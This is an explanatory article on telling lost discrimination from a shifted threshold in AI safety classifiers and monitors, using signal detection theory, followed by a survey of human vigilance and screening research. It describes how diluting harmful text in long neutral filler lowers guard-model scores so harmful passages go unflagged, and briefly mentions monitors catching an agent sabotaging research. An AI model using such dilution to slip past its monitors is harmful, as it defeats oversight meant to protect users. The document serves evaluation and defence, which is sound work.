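# Lost discrimination or a shifted threshold: diagnosing degraded safety classifiers

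## What sensitivity and criterion measure

A safety classifier is a program that sorts the text going into or coming out of an AI system into harmful and harmless. Companies that offer large language models use such classifiers to block dangerous requests and to catch a model that does something dangerous unasked. Developers have trained and tested most of them on short texts, but the texts they handle in use are getting longer. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, embedded harmful and harmless passages in neutral text from Wikipedia and ran 15 classifier configurations on the result. When inputs grew from about 250 to about 33,000 words, the share of harmful passages that the classifiers caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless passages that they let through fell by only about one point.

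A safety classifier can start catching less harmful text for two reasons. It may have become worse at telling harmful text from harmless, so that it now gives both similar scores. Or it may tell them apart as well as before but require stronger evidence before flagging anything. The misses alone are not enough to tell which has happened, and the repair depends on it. An engineer can lower a threshold that has become too high, but if the classifier has become worse at telling the two kinds of text apart, lowering the threshold catches more harmful text only by also raising more false alarms.

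Signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, separates lost discrimination from a shifted threshold. It applies to any task that involves sorting cases into two kinds on imperfect evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists recognition memory, lie detection, medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection among its uses.

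### Guard models, monitors and their scores

Many current safety classifiers are language models. Developers train guard models to label a user's prompt, or another model's response, as safe or unsafe. Monitors read another AI system's actions or transcript and flag harmful conduct, such as an AI agent sabotaging the research it was assigned. According to *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026), developers typically build monitors by giving a general-purpose model a written instruction, without special training for the task.

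Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before a model writes a token, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and converts the logits into probabilities. A guard model's verdict depends on the logits of two tokens, say "safe" and "unsafe". Chen and colleagues subtract the safe label's logit from the unsafe label's logit and call the difference the margin. When the margin is positive, the unsafe label is more likely and the guard model flags the input.

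The margin is a score, a number that is higher when the classifier rates the input as more harmful. Martin and Roger instead instruct a model to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and their score is the probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of "1" and "0". This is the margin on another scale, where one half corresponds to a margin of zero. If the model reasons in writing first, the probability of its final digit no longer reflects its confidence, so they ask it for a rating from 0 to 100.

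Even when a classifier returns only a verdict, it is useful to think of that verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cut-off.

### Two distributions and a threshold

A safety classifier gives harmful items higher scores on average than harmless ones, but the two sets of scores overlap because some harmful requests use innocent words and some harmless ones, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses, look alarming. The classifier flags items that score above a threshold. The hit rate, which machine-learning papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items it flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items it flags.

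Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate this with two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The lower curve has a mean of 0 and the higher one a mean of 2. With the threshold at 0.5, the hit rate is 93% and the false-alarm rate is 31%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would cut false alarms to about 7%, but hits would drop to about 69%. Moving the threshold always raises or lowers both rates together. Getting more hits and fewer false alarms at once requires reducing the overlap between the curves.

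The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Moving the threshold moves the classifier along its curve, while changing how much the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap changes the curve itself. The area under the curve (AUC) therefore measures how well the scores separate the two groups, regardless of the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Martin and Roger use AUC as their default measure. For very strong classifiers, they switch to a variant that counts only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because a deployed classifier has to work at low false-alarm rates.

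Discrimination is how well the scores separate the two kinds of item, wherever the cut-off lies. Psychologists usually call it "sensitivity", a term from early hearing experiments, in which listeners with sharper ears were better at telling a tone from silence. In medicine, though, a test's sensitivity is its hit rate, the share of sick people it catches. A loss of sensitivity in the medical sense can therefore come from a raised threshold or from worse discrimination, while in the psychological sense it means only worse discrimination.

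Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949, before signal detection theory existed, the president of the Radiological Society of North America drew attention to radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, which people found worrying and hard to explain. The radiologists disagreed partly because they applied different thresholds. The profession responded by having them read all the images once with a low threshold, then reread the positives with a high one.

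### The formulas for d′ and c

The usual measure of discrimination in signal detection theory is d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations. One can compute it from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z gives the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a given proportion of the normal curve lies, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64. If 5% of harmless items exceed the threshold, the threshold must be 1.64 standard deviations above the harmless mean. If 90% of harmful items exceed it, the harmful mean must be another 1.28 above the threshold. The means are then about 2.93 standard deviations apart, which equals z(0.9) − z(0.05) before rounding. A d′ of 0 means that the classifier cannot separate harmful items from harmless ones at all.

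The companion measure is the criterion, c, which locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two means:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

At c = 0 the threshold sits halfway, and the classifier misses harmful items at the same rate as it falsely flags harmless ones. It flags less readily when c is positive and more readily when c is negative. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) apply the same two formulas to chatbot refusals. They count refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

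Neither formula works when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common remedy changes only the extreme rates: with n items, a rate of 0 becomes 0.5/n and a rate of 1 becomes (n − 0.5)/n. They say this biases measures of discrimination and may be less satisfactory than the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of harmful items and to the number of harmless items, before the rates are computed. A classifier with no false alarms on 50 harmless items then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5/51, or about 1%. Advocates of the log-linear correction recommend applying it to all rates, not only extreme ones. The correction makes the calculation possible but adds no information. At a hit rate of 60%, d′ would be about 2.6 with no false alarms on 50 harmless items, but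 near 3.1 with none on 200, because the corrected false-alarm rate would fall to 0.25%. This dependence on the number of items is one reason d′ is hard to trust when the false-alarm rate is near zero.

Using d′ means assuming that both distributions are normal and have the same spread. Testing either assumption requires graded scores rather than verdicts alone. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applied signal detection theory to models answering factual questions, found unequal spread in every model it tested. It also found that temperature, the setting for randomness in a model's output, moved discrimination and criterion together.

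The evidence so far mostly supports applying the split between sensitivity and criterion to language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined manipulations that ought to shift only a model's readiness to give one answer over the other. In the 14 comparisons where no condition was saturated, the criterion shifted reliably every time. d′ shifted reliably in three of them, and its average change across all 14 was 0.10. Across all 72 comparisons, d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. These changes are small compared with the drops of one or two units discussed below, but they suggest that a change of 0.1 in d′ is too small to support a diagnosis.

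### One fall in hits, three explanations

Suppose a guard model flags 90% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones when inputs are short. Its sensitivity, d′, is 2.93 and its criterion, c, is 0.18. On long inputs it flags only 60% of harmful items, although the cut-off is the same.

If the scores are normal and their spread has not changed, the hit rate alone is enough to show that the mean score of harmful items has fallen from 1.28 to 0.25 standard deviations above the cut-off, a drop of about 1.03. Whether the classifier has lost discrimination or its threshold has shifted also depends on how the scores of harmless items have changed, which the hit rate does not measure.

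The harmless scores may have fallen by as much as the harmful ones. The gap between the two distributions is then unchanged, so d′ is still 2.93, and the false-alarm rate has dropped from 5% to about 0.4%. If the harmless scores have instead stayed where they were, the false-alarm rate is still 5% and d′ has fallen to 1.90. A worse possibility is that the harmless scores have risen by as much as the harmful ones have fallen. The midpoint between the distributions then stays in place, so c is unchanged, but the false-alarm rate rises to about 27% and d′ falls to 0.87.

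| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | AUC | Hits with the threshold reset to 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short inputs | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 90% |
| Long inputs, harmless scores fall equally | 60% | 0.4% | 2.93 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 90% |
| Long inputs, harmless scores stay put | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 60% |
| Long inputs, harmless scores rise | 60% | 27% | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 22% |

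The AUC values in the table follow from d′ under the same assumptions of normal scores and equal spread. The three long-input rows have the same hit rate but differ in most other values. A test set that contains only harmful items cannot distinguish between them, however large it is.

In the row where harmless scores stay put, c rises from 0.18 to 0.70, although the guard model flags exactly as many harmless items as before. The harmful distribution has moved towards the harmless one, so the midpoint between them has moved too, and the unchanged cut-off now lies further above it. Read alone, the rise in c could be mistaken for a raised threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov list as an advantage of c that changes in d′ do not affect it. That holds for an observer who keeps the cut-off at a constant distance from the midpoint, but a deployed classifier usually has its cut-off at a fixed score, so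 a loss of discrimination can raise c by itself. For this reason, c should be read together with the false-alarm rate. If c has risen and false alarms have fallen, the threshold has risen relative to harmless items, whereas a higher c with steady false alarms suggests that the scores of harmful items have fallen.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that values of the criterion c from different benchmarks are not comparable, because a criterion computed from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. Comparing short with long versions of the same items avoids most of this problem.

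### When the scores slide and the cut-off stays

A classifier's threshold can rise in effect even when nobody changes a setting. The guard models described above flag an input when the unsafe label has the higher logit, which fixes the threshold at a margin of zero for inputs of every length. A model flags an item with score s when s exceeds the threshold t. If long inputs lower every score by the same amount k, the condition becomes s − k > t, which is equivalent to s > t + k. So when both distributions shift towards "safe" by the same amount, a fixed threshold flags the same items that a raised threshold would have flagged without the shift. In the worked example, a shift of 1.03 standard deviations in both distributions has the same effect as raising the threshold by 1.03.

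Researchers often lengthen a test item by surrounding it with harmless filler text, which could cause such a slide. If a guard model's score partly reflects how much of the whole input looks harmful, filler would lower the score of every input, including the innocent question about lethal doses that used to score just above the cut-off. The guard model could still rank the harmful inputs above the harmless ones.

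Any change to the scores that preserves their order, not only a uniform shift, leaves the ROC curve unchanged. For example, if the distance between the harmful and harmless means halves in logits and the standard deviation of each distribution also halves, d′ stays the same, because it is the distance between the means in standard deviations. A smaller gap in logits therefore doesn't prove that the classifier has lost discrimination.

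Chen and colleagues measured the margin on harmful passages in six guard models, at both ends of the length range. The margin shifted towards "safe" as neutral text accumulated, and in several models it crossed zero. They link this shift to a fall in the models' attention to the harmful passage. These measurements help explain why hits fall, but they cover only harmful passages, whose scores shift downward in all three long-input rows of the table. Choosing between the rows also requires results on harmless passages, which their recall figures include.

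### Why accuracy, F1 and recall mix the two causes

Recall is another name for the hit rate, so it has the same problem. Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, also takes harmless items into account. But it combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one number, and different pairs of rates can produce the same accuracy. Stanislaw and Todorov list accuracy among the measures that confound discrimination with bias, along with the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the difference between those two.

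In the worked example, accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items is 92.5% for short inputs. It falls to 79.8% if both distributions shift together, and to 77.5% if only the harmful one shifts. An evaluator with a few hundred items could hardly tell these two figures apart, although the classifier keeps all of its discrimination in the first case and loses a third of its d′ in the second.

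Dong and colleagues found a real pair of this kind. On a benchmark that tests whether a language model calls a software tool when it should, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini separated examples that needed a call from those that didn't about equally well, with balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of example) of 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have, so the two models needed opposite corrections.

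F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful), also barely distinguishes the two cases. On the balanced test set it is 0.92 for short inputs, 0.75 if both distributions shift and 0.73 if only the harmful one does. Published results confirm that changing the threshold alone can change F1 substantially. *GuardNet*, a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (inputs designed to make a model ignore its rules or its instructions), went from an F1 of 0.77 to 0.92 when its developers swept the threshold. *GuardNet* (2026) describes the scores as informative but shifted relative to the default cut-off. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. Choosing the best threshold on the same items used to compute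 F1 inflates the result somewhat. Even so, F1 changed by 15 points in *GuardNet* with no change in the classifier, so a drop in F1 does not necessarily mean a drop in ability.

Accuracy and F1 also depend on the share of harmful items in the test set. In most deployments harmful inputs are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of the traffic and both distributions slide as in the worked example. Accuracy then rises from 95.0% to 99.2%, because false alarms on the harmless 99% almost vanish, and F1 rises from 0.26 to 0.61, even though the guard model misses four times as many harmful inputs as before. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the share of harmful items in this way, which is a good reason to report them separately.

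### The matched false-alarm comparison

The most direct way to separate the effects of lost sensitivity and a shifted criterion on the hit rate is the matched false-alarm comparison, which gives the classifier the same false-alarm rate in both conditions. The procedure finds the threshold that, say, 5% of harmless short inputs exceed, and the threshold that 5% of harmless long inputs exceed. These thresholds will generally differ. It then compares the hit rate on harmful short inputs at the first threshold with the hit rate on harmful long inputs at the second.

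Whatever fall in hits remains is one that no resetting of the threshold can remove at that false-alarm rate. The rest of the original fall came from the threshold. Written out, with each term a hit rate:

short − long at the old threshold = (long at the reset threshold − long at the old threshold) + (short − long at the reset threshold)

The first bracket is the part of the fall in hits that resetting the threshold recovers, and the second is the part that remains. The last column of the table gives the results for the worked example. If both distributions shifted by the same amount, resetting the threshold brings hits back to 90%, recovering the whole 30-point fall. If the harmless scores did not move, the threshold is already at 5% false alarms, so resetting it recovers none of the fall.

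When harmless scores have risen, the recoverable part of the fall in hit rate is negative. The guard model caught 60% of harmful items only because it also flagged 27% of harmless ones. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless items, the hit rate is 22%. The raw hit rate fell by 30 points, but the fall at a 5% false-alarm rate is 68 points.

Real cases will often involve both a shifted threshold and lost discrimination. If the false-alarm rate on long inputs had been 1%, d′ would be 2.58, and resetting the threshold to give 5% false alarms would raise the hit rate from 60% to about 82.5%. About 22 of the 30 lost percentage points would then be due to the threshold and about 8 to lost discrimination.

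An evaluator who has the scores can make the comparison by counting how many items lie above a cut-off, without assuming normal curves or equal spread. An evaluator who has only verdicts must use d′ to estimate what the hit rate H would have been at another false-alarm rate F. The formula is H = Φ[z(F) + d′], where Φ turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Gupta and Tanwisuth use this formula to draw ROC curves. It also produced the estimates in the worked example, and its accuracy depends on how well the assumptions behind d′ hold.

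The harmless items have to come from the condition under test. A threshold set on short harmless inputs may produce far more or far fewer false alarms on long ones, and the evaluator wants to measure that shift. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal states, tests for it by setting a threshold on one collection of harmless inputs to meet a false-alarm budget and measuring the false-alarm rate on another. It also separates changes in AUC, which concern the ranking of attacks against harmless inputs, from changes in the hit rate at a threshold reset to the budget. These changes can differ because AUC averages over all false-alarm rates, so a classifier's hit rate may fall at a 1% false-alarm rate while its AUC barely changes. For a classifier that has to run at 1%, the matched comparison at 1% is the one to use.

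### What each diagnosis calls for

If resetting the threshold recovers the hits, the classifier does not need retraining. The operator scores harmless inputs of the relevant length, picks the cut-off that meets the false-alarm budget, and applies it to inputs of that length. This requires access to the scores. If a classifier returns only a verdict, the operator may be able to adjust the criterion less precisely by rewording the classifier's instruction, since *Represented but misread* found that the criterion depends on the model and its prompt together.

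Restoring lost discrimination requires changing the classifier's scores. Chen and colleagues propose cutting a long input into chunks and classifying each one, so that a harmful passage makes up more of what the guard model reads at a time. More chunks also create more chances for a false alarm, so the gain needs to be checked at a matched false-alarm rate. Another option is further training. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cyber misuse and raised its AUC from 0.84 to 0.94 when it reasoned before answering, which changing the threshold could not have done.

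Dong and colleagues tried both kinds of intervention on models that decide whether an action is warranted. Adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations moved the criterion. Training a model to imitate an altered copy of itself also moved the criterion, with no significant change in discrimination. Training on the correct answers raised discrimination but moved the criterion too, so one should set a classifier's threshold again after retraining it.

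A wrong diagnosis leads to either more false alarms or unnecessary retraining. Suppose the harmless scores in the worked example stayed the same, but the operator blames the threshold and lowers it until the hit rate is back at 90%. The false alarm rate then rises from 5% to about 27%. If the harmless scores had risen, reaching the same hit rate would mean flagging about two thirds of all harmless inputs. The opposite mistake is to spend weeks retraining a classifier whose scores have only shifted, when a new threshold would have fixed the problem at once.

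Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because the inspectors become less willing to reject items, and that this finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults.

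## Human watchkeepers and baggage screeners

In the early 1960s, psychologists were asking whether people who watch for rare signals, such as radar operators and factory inspectors, miss them because of lost discrimination or a raised threshold. They later asked the same question about radiologists and airport baggage screeners. Their answer has changed more than once, partly because their standard measures can show a loss of discrimination where there is none. Tests of safety classifiers can have the same fault.

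### The clock test

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well radar operators stayed attentive during a watch. He simulated the job in the laboratory with a pointer that moved round a clock-like dial in small jumps, about one a second. Rarely, and at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump, and the watcher had to press a key. A session typically lasted two hours.

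*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts the results Mackworth published in 1948. Watchers detected fewer signals after the first half hour, whether they were watching or listening. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have since found it in hundreds of experiments.

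For the next fifteen years, researchers described the decline in detection almost entirely by the number of signals missed. That left open whether a watcher in the second hour could no longer see the double jump, or saw something but no longer thought it worth reporting.

### Watchers who become less willing to report

Researchers had mostly treated false alarms as guesses and used them only to correct the number of hits. But the psychologist Colquhoun noticed that in some of his studies false alarms rose and fell with hits, as they would if the watcher's threshold were moving. Donald Broadbent discussed false alarms at a symposium in 1961 and said he strongly suspected that the decline in hits over a watch came from a shift in this threshold, called the criterion, and not from a loss of discrimination, measured by d′.

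He and Margaret Gregory tested this with confidence ratings. In their 1965 experiments a light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the watcher had to pick out the slightly brighter flashes. After each flash the watcher answered yes or no and said whether he was sure. Like a guard model's graded scores, these ratings provide several thresholds, so one session yields several points on the ROC curve. Broadbent and Gregory found no sign that d′ fell during the watch. They had also blamed a stricter criterion in a 1963 paper, but Klein and Feltmate point out that hits did not decline in that study, so there was no decrement to explain.

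J. Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. Their watchers looked for brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand. The watchers' d′ fell as the watch went on, even in a forced-choice version, where willingness to report a signal cannot affect the result. Most of the conditions also produced many false alarms.

Two reviews by John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, supported Broadbent's view. The first, written with Kristofferson in 1970, listed more than ten studies that found no fall in d′. Many of the studies that did find a fall had used the same continuously moving clock. The second, in 1977, added about 30 newer applications. In almost all the studies, the criterion became stricter over time, and this often explained the whole decline in hits. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%, which would lower a d′ of 2.93 to 2.3.

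Watchers may become stricter because they try to report signals about as often as they think signals occur. They start a watch expecting too many, often because practice sessions contained more, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Craig found strong support for this in a reanalysis of 30 published studies. This explanation also fits a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, who showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked whether one was slightly larger. The criterion rose over time, more so when targets were rare, and d′ stayed the same.

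### Fast events compared from memory

In 1977, Parasuraman and Davies tried to reconcile the conflicting results by classifying the tasks. In a simultaneous task, such as detecting a tone in a burst of noise, everything the watcher needs for the judgement is present at once. In a successive task, the watcher has to compare each event with a standard held in memory. They concluded that discrimination declined only in successive tasks with a high event rate, roughly one event every 2.5 seconds or faster.

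Parasuraman tested the claim directly in 1979. Listeners heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, the target was a 1,000-hertz tone hidden in a noise burst. In the successive task, every sound was a 1,000-hertz tone, and the target was a slightly louder one. Listeners rated their confidence after every sound, so Parasuraman could estimate d′ from ROC curves. Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, which indicates a stricter criterion, but d′ declined only in the fast successive task. Listeners in that condition therefore showed both a stricter criterion and poorer discrimination, and the poorer discrimination was detectable only from the ROC data.

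A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues broadened the evidence for lost discrimination. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies from 1980 to 1992. For each condition, they divided the difference in measured discrimination between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the variability in the data. Discrimination declined in the great majority of conditions, and the average effect was 0.71. The decline also appeared outside fast successive tasks. The effect averaged 0.72 in the 45 fast successive conditions with sensory signals, 0.74 in 30 fast simultaneous conditions, and 0.91 in seven slow simultaneous conditions.

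The event rate still mattered in a regression on the same data, but only for some kinds of task. In successive tasks with sensory signals, for instance, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. See and colleagues concluded that watchers lose some ability to tell signals from non-signals in a wide range of settings, and many psychologists accepted this for two decades.

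### When there are almost no false alarms

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that the apparent loss of discrimination could be an artefact. A stricter criterion leaves d′ unchanged only if false alarms fall along with hits. Many modern vigilance tasks are so short and easy that watchers make almost no false alarms from the start. When their criterion becomes stricter, the hit rate falls but the false-alarm rate has almost no room to fall, so the computed d′ drops even though the watchers discriminate as well as before.

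For example, a watcher might have a true d′ of 3.5 throughout her watch and see 100 non-signals early and another 100 late. If her threshold rises from 2.5 to 3.1 standard deviations above the mean of the non-signals, her hit rate falls from 84% to 66%. Her underlying false-alarm rate also falls, from 0.6% to 0.1%, but with 100 non-signals she would average less than one false alarm in each period, and about half the time she would make none in either. An evaluator who counts zero in both periods and applies the common correction of 0.5/n enters a false-alarm rate of 0.5% both times.

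| Period | Hits | False alarms counted | True d′ | Computed d′ | True c | Computed c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 84% | 0 of 100 | 3.50 | 3.57 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Late | 66% | 0 of 100 | 3.50 | 2.99 | 1.35 | 1.08 |

The computed d′ drops by almost 0.6, although her true d′ does not change. The computed criterion rises by only 0.3, half the true rise. With 10,000 non-signals in each period, she would make about 62 false alarms early and 10 late, and the computed d′ would be 3.5 both times.

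Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, accept the argument and conclude that vigilance research needs tasks that reliably produce false alarms. They recommend one in which people watch a stream of pictures, most lasting 800 milliseconds, and respond to the few that last 1,120. The detection rate drops within about three minutes, so an experimenter can produce the decrement several times in one session. False alarms are rare in this task too, so they suggest using rewards, instructions or more frequent targets to make people readier to respond.

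Thomson and colleagues produced false alarms by adding difficult non-targets, which they called lures. People watched a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For a second group, some named creatures without four legs, and these lures were as frequent as the targets. Computed over all responses, d′ fell and the criterion rose in both groups. When Thomson and colleagues compared targets with lures alone, the criterion still rose but d′ no longer fell.

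Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that the lures add a third distribution between the ordinary non-targets and the targets, which makes the task unsuitable for measuring either discrimination or bias. They also pointed out that a scarcity of false alarms distorts measures of the criterion as well as d′, so one cannot cite it to dismiss a loss of discrimination and then accept the measured criterion shift as accurate. The example above supports this second point, since the computed c showed only half of the true shift. But it doesn't establish that discrimination declined, because if both measures are unreliable when the false-alarm rate is near zero, the data support neither diagnosis.

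Fraulini and colleagues also cite the meta-analysis, which found a decline in both d′ and A′, an alternative measure that researchers often describe as free of assumptions about the distributions. This agreement is weaker evidence of lost discrimination than it looks, because the same shift in criterion can distort both measures. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which a more extreme criterion lowered A′ while true discrimination stayed fixed.

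In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, two of the critics, Hancock and Szalma (2019), reported a partial laboratory replication of the experiment with lures, using 130 participants. The results matched those of Thomson and colleagues when the analysis used nonparametric and corrected measures.

How much of the older evidence the argument undermines depends on how many studies had false-alarm rates near zero. It does not apply to the 1963 experiments of J. Mackworth and Taylor, whose watchers made many false alarms, or to Parasuraman's listeners, who made enough false alarms for the number to fall, as it did. Klein and Feltmate therefore consider it unwarranted to rule out real losses of discrimination in all vigilance tasks, though they agree that a measured loss can be an artefact.

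### Lapses of attention

A watcher may also miss a signal because he is looking out of the window. In 1963, Jerison and Pickett proposed studying the watcher's decisions about whether to attend to the display at all. During such a lapse, the response does not depend on the signal, so the lapse is neither a stricter criterion nor poorer discrimination.

An evaluator cannot detect lapses of attention from hit and false-alarm rates alone. A watcher who flags 90% of signals and 5% of non-signals has a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. If his attention then lapses on one event in five, and he never responds during a lapse, his hit rate falls to 72% and his false-alarm rate to 4%, which gives a d′ of 2.33 and a c of 0.58. The evaluator would conclude that he discriminates less well and has adopted a stricter criterion, even though he judges the events he attends to just as he did before.

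Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* why more of the same data would not help. Four things may have changed: discrimination, the cut-off, how often the watcher lapses, and how often he guesses "yes" during a lapse. A yes-or-no experiment yields only two numbers, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which are not enough to determine all four.

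To separate the possible causes, McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signal and plotted the share of "yes" responses against it, which gives an S-shaped line called a psychometric curve. A stricter cut-off shifts the curve towards stronger signals, and poorer discrimination makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top below 100%, since an inattentive watcher misses even the most obvious signal, and guesses raise its bottom above zero. They compared the curves from the start and end of a task to estimate each change separately.

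Their first study, with 99 young adults, found all three suspected causes: a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of discrimination. Later work has mostly confirmed the first two and cast doubt on the third. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2022) applied the method to data from 553 people on a different attention task. According to Klein and Feltmate, evidence for lapses replaced the earlier evidence for lost discrimination in those data. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) found the three changes its title lists. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, also attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.

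*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested for lost discrimination under conditions chosen to make it more likely. The 356 participants judged whether two small marks on a screen were further apart than a set distance. The marks sat in moving visual noise, and a new pair appeared every 1.5 seconds. The researchers found decisive evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses, and decisive evidence against a loss of discrimination. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show a loss and traced the result to a badly specified statistical model.

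Most of these experiments used simple visual judgements. Gyles and colleagues wanted a task that depended on thinking, and theirs resembles the work of a software monitor. They told participants to imagine being cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers, each representing the activity on one server, and had to decide whether the four together indicated normal or malicious activity. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, with wide overlap. One event in five was malicious, and the watch lasted 12 minutes.

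Gyles and colleagues analysed data from 180 participants, whose hit and false-alarm rates each fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, too little to count as a decrement. In their fitted model, however, lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of events, and participants guessed "malicious" less often when they lapsed. Participants' estimates of the average reading also became more precise, which improved discrimination, while their cut-off stayed the same. Gyles and colleagues found that these changes had small effects on the response rates and partly cancelled each other. A stable hit rate is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

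They also question whether signal detection theory fits some of the earlier tasks that required thought. When people have to say whether one digit of a pair is odd and the other even, anyone who looks carefully can tell. Errors are then probably slips or guesses rather than the result of overlapping evidence, and a fall in d′ may be spurious. The same doubt applies to Thomson and colleagues' task involving four-legged creatures, since nobody who reads the word "duck" properly would think a duck has four legs.

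Recent evidence suggests that criterion shifts and lapses usually cause the vigilance decrement, and that lost discrimination is a possible but less common cause. McCarley or Yamani took part in several of these studies, so more work from other laboratories would make the conclusion firmer. In *Advances in vigilance research* (September 2026), Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek still described the decrement as unexplained after more than 75 years.

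### Rare targets in luggage and X-rays

The signals in a vigilance task are usually brief, whereas baggage screeners and radiologists keep each image on the display until they move on. But their targets are extremely rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, while a typical laboratory search has a target in half of the images.

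In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested people on an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards and tumours, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and security officers are also susceptible to it.

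The evidence that the criterion is responsible is stronger here than for the vigilance decrement. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 40–60% of trials to one with targets in 1–30%. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Discrimination was lower by 0.13 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.11 to 0.37, so the data are compatible with either no change or a modest loss.

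The 1.80 figure may be too high. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. But the effect is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

Becoming stricter when targets are rare is also a sensible policy for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. If a share p of the items are targets, and the two distributions are normal with equal spread, the criterion that maximises correct answers is

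c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

At p = 50% this gives c = 0, and a screener with a d′ of 2.93 misses about 7% of targets. At p = 1% the best criterion is 1.57, and the same screener misses 54% of targets and falsely flags about one harmless bag in 800. The screener has lost no discrimination and makes fewer total errors than it would at c = 0. The higher criterion is wrong only because a missed weapon does far more harm than an unnecessary bag search, and accuracy weights the two errors equally.

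Screeners seem to learn how rare targets are partly from feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted about one standard deviation further in studies that gave people feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. When people sort single items into categories without feedback, the criterion can even move the other way. People who see fewer examples of a category begin to include items they would previously have left out.

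However, a leading account of the effect by Wolfe and Van Wert adds a second threshold, which governs how long a person searches before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research that supports this account, showing that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. A screener who never looks at the corner containing a knife cannot report the knife, however low the reporting threshold. Such a miss is more like a lapse than the result of a strict criterion, although the two may look alike in a table of hits and false alarms.

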